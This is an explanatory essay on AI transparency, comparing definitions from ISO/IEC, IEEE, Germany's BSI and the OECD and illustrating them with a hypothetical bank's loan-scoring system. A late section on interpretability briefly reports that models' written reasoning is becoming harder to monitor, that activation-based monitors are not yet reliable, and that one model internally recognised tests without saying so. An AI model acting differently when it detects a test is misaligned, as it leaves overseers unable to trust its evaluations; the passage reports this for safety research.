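# Transparency of AI systems: function, decisions, development and communication

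## What is a transparent AI system?

An AI system is transparent when the people with a stake in it receive relevant, honest information about it in a form they can use. That information has four dimensions. Function covers what the system is for, what it can do, how well it performs and where it fails. Decision rationale is why it produced a particular output. Development process covers how people built, tested and changed the system, what data they used, and who is responsible for it. Communication covers how and when people learn that AI is in use, and what they then need to know. Other authors divide transparency into different dimensions.

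Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, trace the term to a metaphor of knowledge as sight, which makes transparency sound good before anyone has settled what should be visible, or to whom. They found the term spreading through academic journals from the 1990s onwards, though their count is loose because physicists use it most, to describe light passing through a material. In politics, anti-corruption campaigners adopted the term in the 1990s, followed by people debating financial crises and company scandals. Economists connect transparency with information asymmetry, where one party knows more than the other, as is often the case when people deal with AI systems.

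### A bank, its software and the people around it

A hypothetical bank uses software to decide on personal loans. This type of system is ordinary, and *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) lists loan recommendation among the uses that a transparency standard from the engineers' association IEEE should cover. An applicant fills in an online form with her income, job, debts and the sum she wants, and the software adds her repayment history from a credit agency. A model turns this information into a numerical score for how likely she is to repay, and a rule compares the score with a cut-off that the bank has chosen. The software then approves or refuses most applications automatically, while a loan officer looks at the ones close to the cut-off. The bank bought the software from a company that had trained the model on records of past loans.

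The model here is only the trained component that takes in the data and returns a score. The system is the whole product: the form, the feed from the credit agency, the model, the cut-off and the loan officer's step. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, also treats models as components that need further parts, such as a user interface, to become AI systems. Other sources are often less clear. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", and many didn't make clear where a model ends and a system begins. The standards bodies ISO/IEC (2022), for instance, define a model as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of something, which is broad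 enough to include physical scale models. Sun and colleagues propose narrower definitions for today's neural networks, in which a model is the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) plus the architecture that arranges them, and a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

The distinction between a model and a system matters when something goes wrong. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data behind its model, then let it return once OpenAI had added disclosures to the service. As Sun and colleagues point out, those remedies applied to the system, while the data may have stayed embedded in the model. In the Chinese AlienChat case, a court convicted the developers of a chatbot application for producing obscene material, after finding that their own components, rather than the underlying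 model, had elicited it. A refusal by the bank may come from the model, but it may equally come from an outdated record at the credit agency or a cut-off that a manager raised last month, and even perfect documentation of the model would reveal neither of these.

The company that sells the bank its software is the provider, the party that develops an AI system or puts it on the market. The bank is the deployer, which the EU AI Act defines as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in private, non-professional use (quoted in Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*). The Act's article on scope, available in the AGORA archive of AI laws, also lists importers, distributors, product manufacturers and affected persons, such as the loan applicant. "Stakeholder" covers all of these, along with the loan officer, the bank's regulator and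 anyone who later investigates a complaint. The bank knows less about the model than its supplier does, and the applicant knows less than the bank and may not even know that there is a model.

### Where the opacity comes from

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why algorithms are opaque to outsiders. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) restates them as deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the opacity that machine learning itself produces at scale. Burrell separated them because they call for different remedies.

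An AI system may be opaque because a software company treats its scoring method as a trade secret, or because a bank keeps its criteria secret for fear that applicants will game them. In these cases, there is no technical obstacle to disclosure. A law, a contract term or a change of policy could make the information available, though the people holding it may have decent reasons to keep it secret.

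Suppose everything about an AI system used for loan decisions is released. The applicant now has several thousand lines of code and a file of numbers, but she learns nothing from them because she cannot read them. The loan officer probably cannot read them either. A translation into plain language, some education, or an expert who can read the material for them would help, but more disclosure of the same kind would not.

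Machine learning models can be hard to understand, even for experts. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, produces the model's rule by adjusting parameters until the model's predictions fit past data. The resulting mathematical relationships can be so complicated that the model's own engineers struggle to explain them. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this difficulty. Prediction opacity concerns what function the trained network has learned, and learning opacity concerns how training led to it. Researchers who understood the trained network perfectly would still have to explain why training produced this network and not another. The paper compares training with the complex systems that natural scientists study and identifies three shared properties: sensitivity to starting conditions, feedback and dependence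 on context.

That third source attracts most of the technical research, and it is also the most convenient excuse for an institution. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) questions this excuse. A principal-agent problem arises when someone with their own interests acts for others who cannot easily monitor them. The paper observes that the organisation making the decisions picks the algorithm and so controls how opaque it is, that opaque models often perform only slightly differently from explainable ones, and that useful disclosures are often feasible even where nobody can explain the algorithm itself. Claims of technical opacity therefore deserve checking. The argument is strongest in cases like the bank's, since a lender can choose a simpler scoring model. It is weaker for a chatbot, because no simple, readable model can do what a large language model does. But the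 point about useful disclosures applies to both. A bank that cannot explain its model's arithmetic can still disclose what data goes in, how often the system errs and who set the cut-off.

The study of a model's internal workings, usually called interpretability, addresses only part of the problem, because two of Burrell's three sources of opacity would remain even if every model were simple.

### A popular word with many meanings

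Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from companies, governments, professional bodies and others, and found transparency in 73 of them. Justice and fairness came second with 68, and no principle appeared in all 84. The figure for transparency doesn't establish a consensus, though later authors have cited it as a sign of one. The survey counted a document if it mentioned transparency or a related term, such as explainability, interpretability, communication or disclosure. The guidelines also differed widely on what should be disclosed: source code, the use of data, a system's limitations, who is responsible for it, even investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits, while the private sector proposed most of the technical solutions. The sample leaned towards rich countries, with more than a third of the documents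 coming from the United States and the United Kingdom. All of the guidelines were written before chatbots reached the general public.

Genovesi and colleagues compared seven prominent documents on AI published between 2019 and 2024, including the EU AI Act, an ISO/IEC vocabulary and an OECD framework, and concluded that no two shared a fully compatible conception of transparency. They did find that all seven treat transparency as dependent on the audience.

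### Four definitions

The broadest definition comes from ISO/IEC (2025), an international standard that classifies the information people may need about an AI system. It defines transparency as the property that "stakeholders receive relevant information about the system", such as its features, limitations, data and design choices. The standard distinguishes this from the transparency of an organisation, which concerns how a company communicates its activities and decisions. The distinction is helpful because a bank can publish annual reports without disclosing anything about its scoring software.

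The wording is inconsistent, though. ISO/IEC later describe transparency as appropriate information being "made available" to stakeholders, which is easier than ensuring that they receive it. A technical manual on the supplier's website is available to the applicant, but she will almost certainly never receive any information from it. Neither version requires the information to be true. Participants in an AI Standards Hub workshop held to inform the drafting had proposed a stricter definition, under which the information would be "meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable", but the published definition includes none of these adjectives.

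The IEEE definition adds a requirement of honesty. In the 2021 draft, as Winfield and colleagues describe it, transparency means that a stakeholder gets information either from the system itself or from the people who designed it. The information must be honest, which rules out deceptive statements as well as false ones; it must bear on the causes of some action, decision or behaviour; and its form and level of detail must be meaningful to the recipient. The drafters included designers because they regard AI as part of a larger system of people and technology, in which designers are responsible for supplying information. If the bank wrote to the applicant that it "considered a range of factors", the letter would not meet this definition even if it were true, because it would give her no information about what caused the refusal.

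The causal condition fits decisions and accidents well, but it fits less neatly the background facts that someone may want before any decision exists, such as where the supplier is based. *Transparency of AI Systems*, written by Müller, Lazar and Heck for the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's national authority for IT security, starts from such facts. It defines transparency as the provision of information about a system's entire life cycle, from planning through updates to decommissioning, and about its "ecosystem". The ecosystem is the context in which people develop, deploy and operate the system, including the provider's location and contact details and the whole supply chain. If the bank's supplier runs its software from outside the EU, the bank has questions to ask about security and data protection that no description of the model would prompt. The information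 is meant to let stakeholders assess the system against their own needs.

The last of the four definitions, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, belongs to a set of AI principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states. The OECD wants those who build and run AI to foster a general understanding of it and to make people aware when they are interacting with it. Where "feasible and useful", they should also explain in plain terms the data and logic behind an output. The OECD goes beyond the other three definitions in asking them to give people harmed by an output enough information to challenge it. It also sets a limit that the others leave out: transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets, which may be trade secrets and may be too complex to help anyone understand an outcome.

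| Definition | Who gives the information | Who receives it | What it must be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | unspecified | relevant stakeholders | relevant or appropriate |
| IEEE, in Winfield and colleagues | the system or its designers | a stakeholder | honest, about causes, meaningful to the recipient |
| BSI, in Müller and colleagues | unspecified | all stakeholders | about the whole life cycle and ecosystem, enough for an assessment |
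| OECD | "AI actors", those who build and run AI | people who use the system or live with its outputs | meaningful, suited to the context, in line with the state of the art |

Two of the four definitions leave out who provides the information, but someone has to provide it. Under all four, transparency is therefore a relation between a system, the people who make or run it, and an audience, so nobody can judge software transparent by inspecting it alone. The scoring system may be completely clear to its engineers, fairly clear to the bank and opaque to the applicant at the same time.

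The relation is also unequal. Busuioc and colleagues (2023) object in *Reclaiming transparency* that the provider usually decides what outsiders see, with no external check on whether its account is accurate. The IEEE condition of honesty addresses this in principle, but in practice an applicant cannot tell an honest explanation from a merely plausible one, so a good deal depends on whether someone else can check it.

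### What people want it for

Winfield and colleagues give three reasons for transparency: when autonomous systems go wrong, someone has to find out how and why; users need to understand the systems; and without transparency nobody can hold anyone to account. The OECD principle adds a fourth reason, which is that transparency lets people contest an outcome.

The information people need about an AI system depends on their role. Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications, and the credit agency's data feed starts to mix up customers who share a name. An engineer needs logs to find the fault. The loan officer needs to know which kinds of application the model handles badly, to judge when to overrule it. The applicant wants to know what to dispute, and a regulator wants to know who approved the system and on what evidence. *Recital 72* of the EU AI Act calls for transparency in high-risk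 systems so that deployers, such as the bank, can understand how a system works and evaluate it. A single document would serve all these people badly, and publishing everything to everyone would give fraudsters useful information, which is why Müller and colleagues recommend as much information as necessary and no more.

Each dimension puts its own question to the bank:

- Function: how often does the system refuse people who would have repaid, and for which applicants does it do worst?
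- Decision rationale: why did it refuse this applicant, and what would have changed the result?
- Development process: which past loans did the supplier train the model on, and who signed off the cut-off?
- Communication: did anyone tell her, before she applied, that software would score her, and whom she could ask about it?

Answering one of these questions well doesn't guarantee good answers to the others. For example, the bank could put a clear notice on its form without knowing what data trained the model, or keep complete test records but send out refusals that give no reasons.

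## What are the dimensions of transparency?

Some writers divide transparency into dimensions other than function, decision rationale, development process and communication, usually because they have a particular user in mind. For example, a company checking its own product needs a different list of dimensions from a bank that has to write to an applicant it has rejected.

### Lists and their purposes

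In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel advising the European Commission, published ethics guidelines that made transparency one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The group divided transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, restates all three closely. Traceability means documenting the datasets, how people gathered and labelled them, the algorithms and the system's decisions. Explainability covers both the technical process and the human decisions around it, such as an organisation's reasons for deploying the system. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with a machine, letting them choose a human instead where this is needed to protect their fundamental rights, and informing users of the system's accuracy and limits.

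The group followed up with the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), which helps organisations identify risks a proposed system might create. Broad headings suit that use because the people filling in the list can look up the details of their own system.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, and The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, had a narrower task. The government asked them to help organisations explain AI decisions to the people affected. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, the part of their 2020 guidance that sets out types of explanation, begins by separating process from outcome. A process-based explanation shows that an organisation governed the system responsibly while designing and using it. An outcome-based explanation clarifies one particular decision. Each of the six types has both halves, and for the refused loan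 applicant they would look roughly like this:

| Type | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | how the bank made sure that it could explain the model's results | why the system refused her, in plain language |
| Responsibility | who is accountable at each stage, including the supplier | whom to contact for a human review, and what happens next |
| Data | where the training and test data came from, and how staff checked them | which data about her the system used, and from what source |
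| Fairness | what the developers did to reduce bias | whether similar applicants got the same result |
| Safety and performance | how accurate, reliable, secure and robust the system proved in testing | whether it ran reliably for this decision |
| Impact | how the bank assessed the effects on people and society | what the refusal means for her, and what could have changed it |

The grid does not divide explanations neatly. The ICO concedes that the responsibility explanation is strictly all about process, although it includes the contact details for a review, and that the fairness of a dataset overlaps with the data explanation. Not every applicant needs all twelve answers. Many organisations that commented on the draft thought they would have to supply everything every time, but ICO (2020) replied that they should consider each item and choose which to provide.

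The status of *Explaining decisions made with AI*, the guidance by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, is unsettled. It was never a statutory code, and according to the notice on it, it was put under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. The ICO still relies on it, and listed it among the guidance it was building on when it asked for evidence on AI agents in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). New regulations oblige the ICO to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026, *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*). In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed that code as future work.

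Process can also be contrasted with behaviour. An outcome is one decision, while behaviour is the pattern across many, such as the share of good borrowers that the bank's system refuses. A supplier can describe a careful design process for a system that behaves badly, and a tester can measure behaviour without knowing anything about the process. Genovesi and colleagues classify the engineering standard IEEE 7000 as concerned with process because it deals almost entirely with how engineers develop a system rather than with the properties of the result.

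The longest of the lists is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), numbered ISO/IEC 12792. It sorts information by what the information is about:

- Context: labour practices, consumer needs and environmental disclosures.
- System: intended purposes, capabilities, functional limitations, precluded uses, risk management, logging, and comparison with alternative systems.
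- Model: the features that the model extracts from input data, the procedure for building it, its hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training), computing hardware and dependence on other models.
- Dataset: provenance, biases and limitations, preparation and maintenance.

ISO/IEC wanted to give suppliers, customers, users and regulators a shared vocabulary, and to provide a base for later standards covering particular industries, regions or technologies. Separate levels are useful in a supply chain because different companies often hold the information for each level. The bank in the example could describe its own system but would have to ask the supplier about the model, and the supplier might have to ask someone else about the data. ISO/IEC sell the standard for 181 Swiss francs, so few loan applicants will read it.

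In *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (2023), Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues argue that policy debates have reduced transparency to technical explainability, and they add three other facets. Mediation is the way words, images and interfaces carry information to people. Literacy is the audience's ability to understand that information. The legal trade-off is between disclosure and the protection of trade secrets, security and personal data. They have doubts about literacy as a policy, because telling people to educate themselves can shift the work of scrutiny from companies and authorities onto individual users. The philosopher Kathleen Creel's three forms of transparency concern how well people can know a computation itself, so they belong with interpretability.

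### Where the lists line up

No two lists divide the same ground in the same way, but most of their contents find a place under the four dimensions.

| Division | Function | Decision rationale | Development process | Communication | Fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | accuracy and limits, which the group files under communication | explainability of outputs | traceability; explainability of design choices | notice that AI is in use | the offer of a human instead; business models |
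| Process and outcome | process, through test results | outcome | process | outcome, through a contact for review | effects on society |
| Process and behaviour | behaviour | behaviour in a single case | process | no place | the organisation's motives |
| ICO and Turing Institute | safety and performance | rationale; data used; fairness and impact for this person | responsibility; training data; steps against bias | contact for review; impact, if people learn of it beforehand | impact on society |
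| ISO/IEC | system level: purposes, capabilities, limitations | no heading of its own; logs and model features help | system governance; model and dataset levels | no heading of its own | labour practices; environment |
| Larsson and colleagues | explanation of the whole model | explanation of one prediction | no facet of its own | mediation | literacy; the legal trade-off |

Labour and environmental context fit worst, and the four dimensions largely leave them out. Part of this context could go under development process, because people label data and training uses electricity, and ISO/IEC list computational costs at the model level. But the electricity a system uses over ten years of service isn't part of its development, and neither is the job of a loan officer whom the bank no longer needs. Someone might also care about a system's carbon footprint, meaning its greenhouse gas emissions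 across the whole life cycle, without caring how it scores applicants.

Other parts of the context are relevant to function. ISO/IEC warn of concept drift, a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. Suppose a recession hits an industry whose workers used to repay their loans reliably. The bank's model becomes less accurate even though nobody has changed it, and a full description of the model would not show this.

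Business interests do not fit neatly into any one dimension. The expert group wanted transparency to cover "the data, the system and the business models" (guidelines quoted in PANELFIT's *Transparency*). Genovesi and colleagues give the example of a health advice app whose maker really wants to build a prediction model for insurers. Describing the app's purpose as "health advice" could be truthful but would leave users unaware of this important aim. Business interests fit best under the development process, if that includes why people built the system, but a record of data and tests would not normally cover them.

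Literacy is a property of the audience, and the legal trade-off limits what information anyone may demand, so neither is a kind of information. Both explain why information doesn't reach people, which a checklist of disclosures can easily leave out.

### Doing well on one dimension and badly on another

The gap between the bank's notices and its refusal letters is one example of how a system can be more transparent in one dimension than in another. There would be a different gap if the bank still used an old paper scorecard with a fixed number of points for each year in a job. The loan officer could tell an applicant exactly where she lost points, but nobody would know which loans the original analysts used to set them, because the development record is gone. The bank's decisions would be transparent, but the scorecard's development would not.

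A developer of a large neural network might publish its training data, code and test results but be unable to say why the network produced a particular answer. A bank might publish accurate error rates for a scoring system that its applicants have never heard of, which would help a regulator but leave the applicants uninformed. Genovesi and colleagues also regard transparency measures as separable in practice: an organisation can tell users that they are dealing with AI, explain the processing to auditors and give access to information about training data, each by its own method.

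Larsson and colleagues cite a 2020 study of real users by Kaur and others, which found that data scientists tended to misuse and overtrust visual explanations of models and failed to notice when the models behaved incorrectly. These were specialists using tools built for them, so the finding doesn't establish how a loan applicant would react, but it is evidence against the idea that providing plenty of explanations is enough to make a system's function transparent.

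### Where the dimensions depend on each other

Separate measures can still rely on the same evidence. Suppose the applicant asks in June why the bank refused her in March. To answer, the bank needs the data the system received in March, the version of the model then running, the cut-off in force and a note of anything the loan officer changed. If the credit agency has since corrected a mistake in her file, running the application again may produce an approval, and even a sophisticated explanation method would then explain the approval rather than the refusal. PANELFIT accordingly treats traceability as an aid to explainability, and ISO/IEC's system level has headings for production data, logging and configuration management, which cover much of what the bank would need.

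Transparency about function also depends on transparency about development. The supplier trained the bank's model on records of past loans, which show repayment only for people who received a loan. Nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid. A high accuracy figure may therefore describe the model's performance on the kind of applicants earlier loan officers approved, and a reader can only discover this by asking where the test data came from. There may be no reliable way to tell how often the system refuses people who would have repaid, which is what matters most to the applicant.

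Some explanations depend on choices that developers made years before. The ICO asks organisations whether they selected a model whose interpretability matches its impact on people, which is much easier to address before the system is in use. Explaining whether an outcome was fair may involve checking whether a similar applicant of a different ethnicity would have received the same decision. The organisation needs data on ethnicity or its proxies to test this, and the ICO acknowledges that access to such data is often limited. The ICO also says an organisation may need to confirm that a decision meets the criteria it set during design, which it can do only if it recorded them.

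Communication depends on the other dimensions for its content, but they also depend on communication. A rejected applicant can't use a precise reason for the refusal if the letter doesn't give an address for disputes. Even a complete notice can achieve little. Larsson and colleagues point to several studies of privacy notices and cookie banners in which most consumers didn't understand how companies collected and used their data. They call the four facets "entangled", which is fair as long as it isn't used as a reason to delay the easy improvements.

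### What standards and regulations require

An organisation that turns to official documents for help will find different demands in each. Genovesi and colleagues compared seven of these documents and found that no two were fully compatible. They chose the documents through discussions linked to Germany's standardisation roadmap for AI, and drew 24 criteria from the texts. Each criterion is a question, such as whether a document distinctly relates transparency to training data, or names regulators as an audience. A relation counted as distinct if the document stated it explicitly or clearly implied it.

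At least two of the researchers read each document and answered yes, no or unclear. If they disagreed, a group of at least five, including the original two, decided. If the group could not fully agree, it recorded "unclear".

The documents agree most on content. All except IEEE 7000 connect transparency with explaining particular outputs. IEEE 7000 covers system design in general, so a company could follow it and keep careful design records without ever giving anyone a reason for a decision. Code, models and training data appear consistently, but many of the documents omit business interests and a model's trained parameters.

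On audiences there is much less agreement:

- All seven include end users, and all but ISO/IEC's 2022 vocabulary explicitly include people whom a system affects without their using it.
- Only four explicitly mention testing or auditing organisations.
- Only the EU AI Act and the German specification VDE 90012 clearly address regulators and public authorities.
- Only the AI Act discusses what one company owes another when it supplies a general-purpose model for the other's product. Most of the rest assume a single manufacturer.

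An OECD classification framework, VDE 90012 and a guideline from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS all discuss transparency without clearly defining it. Only ISO/IEC's vocabulary explicitly extends transparency to a system's retirement, and the researchers found no concrete measures for that stage. The bank would therefore get no guidance on what to tell past applicants about their data after it switches the system off.

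Some of these differences are reasonable. Most of the documents date from before large language models were widely available, and the AI Act deliberately leaves technical measures to later standards. The study is also a pilot with a European focus, and its ratings involve judgement. The researchers say "unclear" refers to the document, not to disagreement among readers, but unresolved disagreement also led to that rating, so outsiders can't tell the two apart. I would put more weight on what is plainly absent, such as regulators, than on the number of unclear entries. The ISO/IEC transparency taxonomy, then still a draft, wasn't among the seven documents, but the researchers named it as a candidate for the next round.

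### Are the lists arbitrary?

The choice of six types of explanation, rather than five or nine, is open to question. Genovesi and colleagues give this doubt some support, because they found that the documents largely define transparency through the measures they propose, without first settling what the concept is for. A list made this way may reflect what its drafters already knew how to do.

The ICO based its six types of explanation on what members of the public said in citizens' juries, and 30 of 39 respondents to its consultation found the types clear. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities and colleges, called them the draft's most significant contribution. This is decent evidence that organisations can use the list, though most of the consultation responses whose sector is known came from private companies, which would give the explanations rather than receive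 them. It's weak evidence that there should be exactly six types. One respondent wanted a "comparability explanation" setting the AI's decision against a human's. The ICO replied that this could fall under safety and performance, but it could reasonably have been a seventh type.

A stronger defence is that each list serves a different user, and its boundaries need only be good enough for that user's work. An applicant preparing a complaint needs to know whom to contact, but doesn't need the hyperparameters that an engineer taking over the supplier's model would. On this view, the ICO's list is no worse for omitting hyperparameters, and ISO/IEC's lack of a heading for the reasons behind a single decision is a fault only if a bank relies on the taxonomy to write its refusal letters. By the same standard, the four dimensions are good enough for most of what the applicant, the loan officer and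 the regulator would ask, but not for someone investigating labour conditions.

The defence is weaker for ISO/IEC, who describe their taxonomy as applicable to any organisation and any application involving an AI system. It also does little to help a supplier with customers in several countries, who has to answer the same questions under different headings. Nor does it do much for a buyer comparing two products whose makers each chose the list that most favours their own system.

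## How does transparency differ from interpretability?

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model's internal workings produce its outputs, whereas transparency depends on whether people receive information. A supplier could fill in every heading of the ISO/IEC taxonomy without understanding how its model turns an application into a score, and engineers who understood the model completely could still tell nobody about it. Most of what people might want to know, such as who set the bank's cut-off, has little to do with the model's internals. Interpretability matters most for the decision rationale, but it also helps with function, because someone who understands a model may be able to predict failures that no test has found.

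The word "transparent" can be confusing because AI ethics uses it in two everyday senses. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* gives both dictionary meanings: an object is transparent if one can see clearly through it, and a process is transparent if it is open to inspection and free from secrets. A company can therefore be entirely open about a neural network even if no one can understand how the network works.

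Explainability, a third idea, is the ability to give a person understandable reasons for a system's outputs by any method, including methods that don't use the model's internals.

### What, how and why

In *AI RMF 1.0*, its January 2023 framework for managing AI risks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the three terms by the question each can answer. Transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability can answer "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability can answer "why" it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. For the refused applicant, what happened is that the system took in her data, returned a score below the cut-off and rejected her. How it happened is the model's calculation. Why it happened might be that her credit history is short, which means for her that waiting a year could help.

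NIST defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of its output in the context of its designed purposes. But researchers who study the internal mechanisms of neural networks call their work interpretability, although it fits NIST's definition of explainability. A bank that asked its supplier for "interpretability" could therefore receive plain-language reasons from one engineer and a diagram of neurons from another.

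"What happened" is also much narrower than NIST's own description of transparency in the same framework, which includes design decisions, training data, intended uses, and who made the decisions about deployment and when. Someone who remembered only the three questions would leave most of the development process out of transparency.

NIST had also defined the terms differently not long before. A draft taxonomy of AI risk from NIST (2021) treated all three as matters of how people perceive a system:

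| Term | 2021 draft | 2023 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | whether the output is enough to evaluate compliance | what happened in the system |
| Explainability | whether people can easily understand the model's operations | how the system made a decision |
| Interpretability | whether people can use the output to make a meaningful decision | why the system made it, and what it means to the user |

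Anyone who meets these words in a contract or a regulation should look for the definition that comes with them.

### What public weights reveal

Some developers publish their models' weights, the parameters adjusted during training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Creel (2019), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, offers a way to work out how transparent this makes the model. She sets aside secrecy and technical illiteracy, and asks what skilled people still can't know about a computation they can inspect.

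Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn input into output. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and input data used.

Someone can have any of these kinds of transparency without the others. Cosmologists implemented the same model with two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that their field hadn't known about. They had known the algorithm, but not everything the code was doing. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays flip bits in the stored data, a fault that nobody could find by studying the algorithm or the code.

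For a neural network with public weights, structural transparency comes closest to being available. Anyone with the weights and an input can trace every neuron's response, layer by layer, to the final output. Creel accepts that for a small network this is a way of knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. For a large network, the tracing may be possible only in principle, because checking the computation by hand could take more than a lifetime.

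Machine learning systems mostly lack functional transparency. Machine learning involves at least two algorithms: the training procedure, which developers wrote and can describe, and the rule that the network learned. A person who traces every neuron still doesn't know how much each one contributed to the result, or why a different network would classify the same picture differently.

Weights give limited help with run transparency. They let a researcher do her own runs, but they don't contain the run a particular person cares about, such as the one behind the bank's refusal in March. Creel also counts knowledge of how people collected the data as part of run transparency. Her example is software that predicts reoffending partly from prior arrests. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the scores will reflect this, but neither the algorithm nor the code will show it.

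Researchers can sometimes infer facts about training data from a trained network. When Google researchers used an image classifier to generate pictures of dumbbells, the pictures included arms. The researchers suspected that the training images had never shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. This clue was unusually easy to spot because anyone can recognise an arm. Readers normally couldn't work out from the weights alone where the data came from, and publishing the weights doesn't oblige a developer to document anything else.

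### Readable models, later explanations and reverse engineering

The simplest way to understand a model is to choose one that people can read. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS, lists linear and logistic regression, decision trees and learned rules among the interpretable types. The bank could show the applicant which branches of a decision tree her application followed, or which attributes carried the most weight in a linear model. If developers choose a less readable model, the catalogue requires them to document why.

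A model of an interpretable type can still be too complex for a person to follow. Creel discusses a test from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, which requires that a person be able to step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. A decision tree with fifty thousand branches would fail this test.

Post hoc explanation uses a separate method to explain a model's output afterwards, without making the model itself any simpler. One such method, LIME, fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. For a diagnostic system, LIME might list sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue as the reasons for diagnosing flu. Creel points out that the diagnostic system neither built that simple model nor used a short list of symptoms to reach its diagnosis. The list can still be useful to a doctor, and it may expose a correlation that makes no medical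 sense. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and a chatbot's written reasoning also raise the question of faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects what caused the output or merely sounds plausible.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer a trained network. Researchers look for components inside it, work out what each one represents and how they interact, and test their explanation by intervening on the network. If this succeeded completely, it would provide the functional transparency that publishing the weights does not.

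### Where reverse engineering stands

Interpretability research is not close to fully explaining neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a change of direction at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components. Over the year before the update appeared in December 2026, the team shifted towards research that it expects to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already moved from ambitious reverse engineering to directly solving practical problems, as Smith reported a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

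Lindsey's reasons concern need as much as difficulty. Developers currently monitor models largely by reading their outputs and written reasoning, which may become less effective as models do more of their work without writing it down. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its work. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. People investigating misbehaviour also want to know what drove a model's decisions, which its outputs may not show.

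One of the more promising tools translates a model's internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two language models. The first turns an activation, a list of numbers inside the network as it processes text, into a description, and the second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Researchers train the pair to make the recovered numbers match the originals, so the description has to carry information about them. Nothing in the training explicitly rewards readable or faithful descriptions, which is a serious gap, although the descriptions did become more informative as training went on. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) uses a different technique to identify concepts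 that a model is ready to put into words, and reports internal reasoning that never appeared in the model's output.

Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but according to Lindsey they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Some researchers are more hopeful about full understanding. Many had concluded that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts, after finding examples such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one early image model were easy to interpret, but Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the interpretable share to 99–100%. In a companion study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues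 (2026) found that neurons were predictable and could be described concisely. Cammarata worked on both studies, which come from the interpretability company Goodfire, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is right, a good description of every neuron would not explain how they work together.

Partial interpretability results can already add to a disclosure. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it had recognised a test, although its output didn't mention this. They checked such cases with independent methods. Test scores alone couldn't have revealed this, and a buyer reading the model's safety scores would want to know about it, because a model that recognises tests may behave differently outside them.

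Finding nothing wrong inside a model is much less informative than finding a problem. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but says that failure to do so "tells us little". A disclosure that researchers looked inside a model and found nothing wrong should therefore name the methods they used and what those methods could have missed. Banks are also interested in interpretability. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interviewed two Barclays analysts about their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability.

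### Four combinations

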